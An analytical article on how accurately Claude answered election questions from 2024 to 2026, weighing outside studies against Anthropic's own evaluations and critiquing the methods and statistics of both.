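Outsiders tested Claude's election answers about three weeks before Anthropic announced its safeguards. On 25 January 2024, more than 40 election officials, AI experts, journalists and others put voters' questions to five models. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the test.

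According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the experts rated about half of all the answers inaccurate, including nearly half of Claude's. Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did worse, at over 60%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better. Claude also had the highest share of biased answers, although the experts rated few answers from any model as biased.

When the experts asked how to register in Nevada, Claude gave a deadline weeks before the election. Nevada began same-day registration in 2019, so someone who missed that deadline and trusted Claude might have stayed home. When they asked about voter fraud in Georgia, Claude replied that it had no definitive evidence either way and that reasonable people could disagree, although official reviews had upheld the state's 2020 result. The experts called this answer extremely harmful.

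Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* acknowledges that the test was small. It analyzed only 26 questions, so each answer changed a model's score by almost four percentage points, and the questions were not a random sample of what voters ask. Teams of two to six people rated the answers by voting aloud or by a show of hands, so members could influence one another. The teams also struggled to define bias, so Claude's poor ranking on bias deserves less weight than its accuracy score.

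The testers used Claude 2 through the API, so the answers may have differed from those on Claude.ai. Anthropic told Proof News that it was addressing accuracy with the new election banner. It said the banner would not appear in the API, but that it was exploring a similar redirect there.

Even on Claude.ai, the banner could not have corrected the Nevada answer, because it only offers a link. Claude still answers the question, and the user can ignore the link. Google took a more restrictive approach in December 2023, announcing that it would limit which election questions its chatbot would answer.

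### How Anthropic tested its fixes

In June 2024 Anthropic described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. Outside experts put each question to Claude several times, checked the replies for accuracy and bias, and wrote down the correct or preferred answer. They asked, for example, which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts and how someone in Cape Town could register for the South African election. They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements, the same weakness the AI Democracy Projects found.

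Anthropic and its partners identified about ten fixes. These included having Claude mention its knowledge cutoff when an answer might be out of date, refer people to authoritative sources, avoid personal opinions on controversial politics, and give longer replies to sensitive questions. The longer replies carried some risk, because Proof News had found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

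Anthropic measured the effect of the fixes with its automated evaluations. One set contained over 700 model-written questions about running EU elections. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 89%, or about 57, to be relevant extensions of the experts' work. Because the sample was small, the share for the whole set could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%, which means that roughly 35 to 140 questions were not.

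Anthropic argued that the large number of questions made up for this noise. More questions reduce random error, but the number of irrelevant questions also grows if the same model writes them in the same way. This matters less when two models answer the same set, because both get the same bad questions. The correctness of the reference answers matters more for a test of accuracy, but Anthropic gave no equivalent figure for it.

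### What the reported gains measure

Anthropic then used EU election questions to test two of the fixes. It reported a 47.2% improvement in how well Claude mentioned its knowledge cutoff where appropriate, and a 10.4% improvement in how often it referred people to authoritative sources.

The text of the post does not make clear whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, and the difference is large. If Claude had mentioned its cutoff in 20% of the relevant answers before the change, a gain of 47.2 percentage points would raise that to 67.2%, while a relative gain of 47.2% would raise it to only 29.4%.

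The cause of the gains is also uncertain. For the cutoff test, Anthropic compared Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus without its system prompt, and the public version of Claude 3 Opus, which includes the prompt. Comparing the two versions of Opus mostly isolates the prompt's effect, because the prompt is the main difference between them. But Anthropic did not specify which pair produced the 47.2% gain. If the gain was measured from Claude 2, it combines the effect of the new prompt with the effects of everything else that changed between the models.

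The 10.4% figure comes from comparing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had fine-tuned to refer people to reliable sources. Opus was also newer and more capable, so it might have referred people elsewhere more often even without the fine-tuning. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped. A fair test would have compared two copies of Opus, one with the fine-tuning and one without.

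Neither figure measures accuracy, since a reply can mention August 2023 as the cutoff, recommend an official website and still give the wrong deadline. Anthropic said the automated test also covered the accuracy of EU election information, but it reported no accuracy score in the text. It also did not report how often the banner appeared or how many people followed its link, in either the June post or its December review.

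A cutoff warning helps most when the facts changed after training ended, as they did with the French snap election of 2024. Anthropic responded to that case by explaining the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and the banner. As evidence, it published one reply from before the change and one from after, but the first came from Claude Opus and the second from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Nevada error was different because same-day registration was already years old when Claude got it wrong. A warning about recent events might even have made that answer look more reliable.

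### The record for 2024

Anthropic reported in December 2024 that it had carried out more than a dozen rounds of expert testing that year. It had tested ahead of elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the UK, France and the EU, and had checked Claude's responses to misinformation daily during the US election period. It had also directed British and French voters to their countries' official election sites.

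Election-related use made up less than 0.5% of activity across Anthropic's products, including the API, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The company used Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic, to study use of the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai from 2 to 8 November. In about two-thirds of election-related conversations, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, policies, current events or political data. Others asked for translations of election information or teaching material about democracy.

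Over the year, Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, from warnings to bans. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on how much misuse took place and how much of it Anthropic detected. If each action dealt with one case, 100 actions could mean 111 cases with 90% detected, or 10,000 cases with 1% detected. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of its detection rate.

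The number of violations Anthropic found is also a poor measure of harm. Most involved political campaigning, much of which the company's rules have allowed since September 2025. In 2024, a volunteer who asked for an honest leaflet could have received a warning, while someone who requested innocent-looking comments for a network of fake accounts might have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic also argued that the danger was limited because people use Claude one to one, and no feed spreads its replies to an audience. That lowers the risk from the chatbot itself, but users can publish its text elsewhere, as happened with the fake accounts and news sites that Anthropic reported in 2026.

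### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Before the midterms, Anthropic published test results for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It counted replies to the 600 policy requests as appropriate if Claude helped with legitimate requests or declined harmful ones.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to 600 policy requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate replies in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
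| Web search used on midterm questions | 92% | 95% |
| Even-handed treatment of political views | 95% | 96% |

Sonnet's 99.8% corresponds to a single failure. Scores this high are reassuring, but they suggest the requests were too easy to separate one good model from another. The influence operation test was harder. It used simulated multi-turn conversations that followed the tactics a manipulator might use, and the models failed 6% to 10% of the time.

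That failure rate matters because a determined user can try again. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic's additional monitoring of its public models might stop someone after the first few.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence operation by itself. Its published tests in 2024 had covered what Claude would write for a person. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. The refusals prevented work that the models were partly able to do.

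Bernard noted that Anthropic's plans for the midterms closely resembled OpenAI's. Bernard also noted that the American right was accusing AI companies of bias against conservatives, which made any work on elections politically risky. This may be one reason Anthropic's April post discussed political bias before misuse and voting information.

### How much misuse did Anthropic find in 2026?

In October 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the election rules.

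The last figure, 0.002%, is small but imprecise. If the whole sample was American, it represents about five conversations, and another week could easily have produced two or ten. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 20 violations, and Anthropic has referred to millions of conversations a day. There were therefore probably far more attempts in 2026 than one might infer from the 100 enforcement actions of 2024, although Claude may have refused many of them.

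Election use then rose sharply. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. When they asked about judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to want help weighing their options or choosing. Anthropic again described misuse as rare.

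Accuracy matters more in these conversations because Claude may be one of the few sources a voter consults about a race for county judge. In a presidential race, the voter has many other sources and may notice a mistake.

### Were Claude's answers accurate in 2026?

Outside testers kept finding errors in chatbots' election answers. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) described a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of the combined election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

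The most specific result for Claude came in October, from research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarised 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. The researchers copied their questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was closer to what people search for than the questions experts asked in 2024.

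In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Claude's rate was one in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Some of these errors were probably harmless, but 5.9% of the voting answers across all seven services could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Gardner did not give that figure for Claude alone or say how many Claude answers were in the sample.

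Gardner's summary also does not specify whether the researchers used Claude through Claude.ai or the API. The 2024 test was limited because it used only the API, not Claude.ai. Gardner's full methodology is due in a final report in November.

Claude's error rate could be different through the API, because developers decide whether to switch on web search and what system prompt to use. But errors that occur only through the API still matter to voters, who may be using Claude inside another company's app without knowing it.

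### How both sets of numbers can be true

Anthropic's near-perfect scores are consistent with the one-in-three error rate because the 600-request test measured compliance with the Usage Policy, not accuracy. If someone asks for the registration deadline in Arizona, Claude acts appropriately by trying to help, even if the date it gives is wrong.

The web search test comes closer to measuring accuracy, but it recorded only whether Claude started a search, not what Claude found or how it used the results. A search can return a page about an earlier election, or Claude can misread a correct page. The models skipped the search on 5% to 8% of questions, which is too few to explain an error rate of one in three if searches normally led to correct answers. Either the searches often failed to prevent errors, or many of the October answers came from a setup in which Claude searched less.

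The scoring method also gave long answers more chances to fail, because the October researchers counted an answer as wrong if any fact in it was outdated or inaccurate. Suppose each of Claude's answers contained 12 facts, each 97% likely to be correct. If the errors were independent, about 31% of the answers would contain at least one mistake and be counted as wrong. How much a mistake matters to a voter depends on which fact is wrong.

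In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information and live results from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Unlike the banner, this change could correct the answer itself. The nonprofit that tested Claude's answers published the error rates it found less than two weeks later, so some or all of those answers may predate the change.

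Errors in chatbots' answers do not necessarily leave voters less informed overall. The UK's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. People who used chatbots to look up political issues gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. The research covered political issues, so it does not show how often a wrong deadline or polling place keeps someone from voting.
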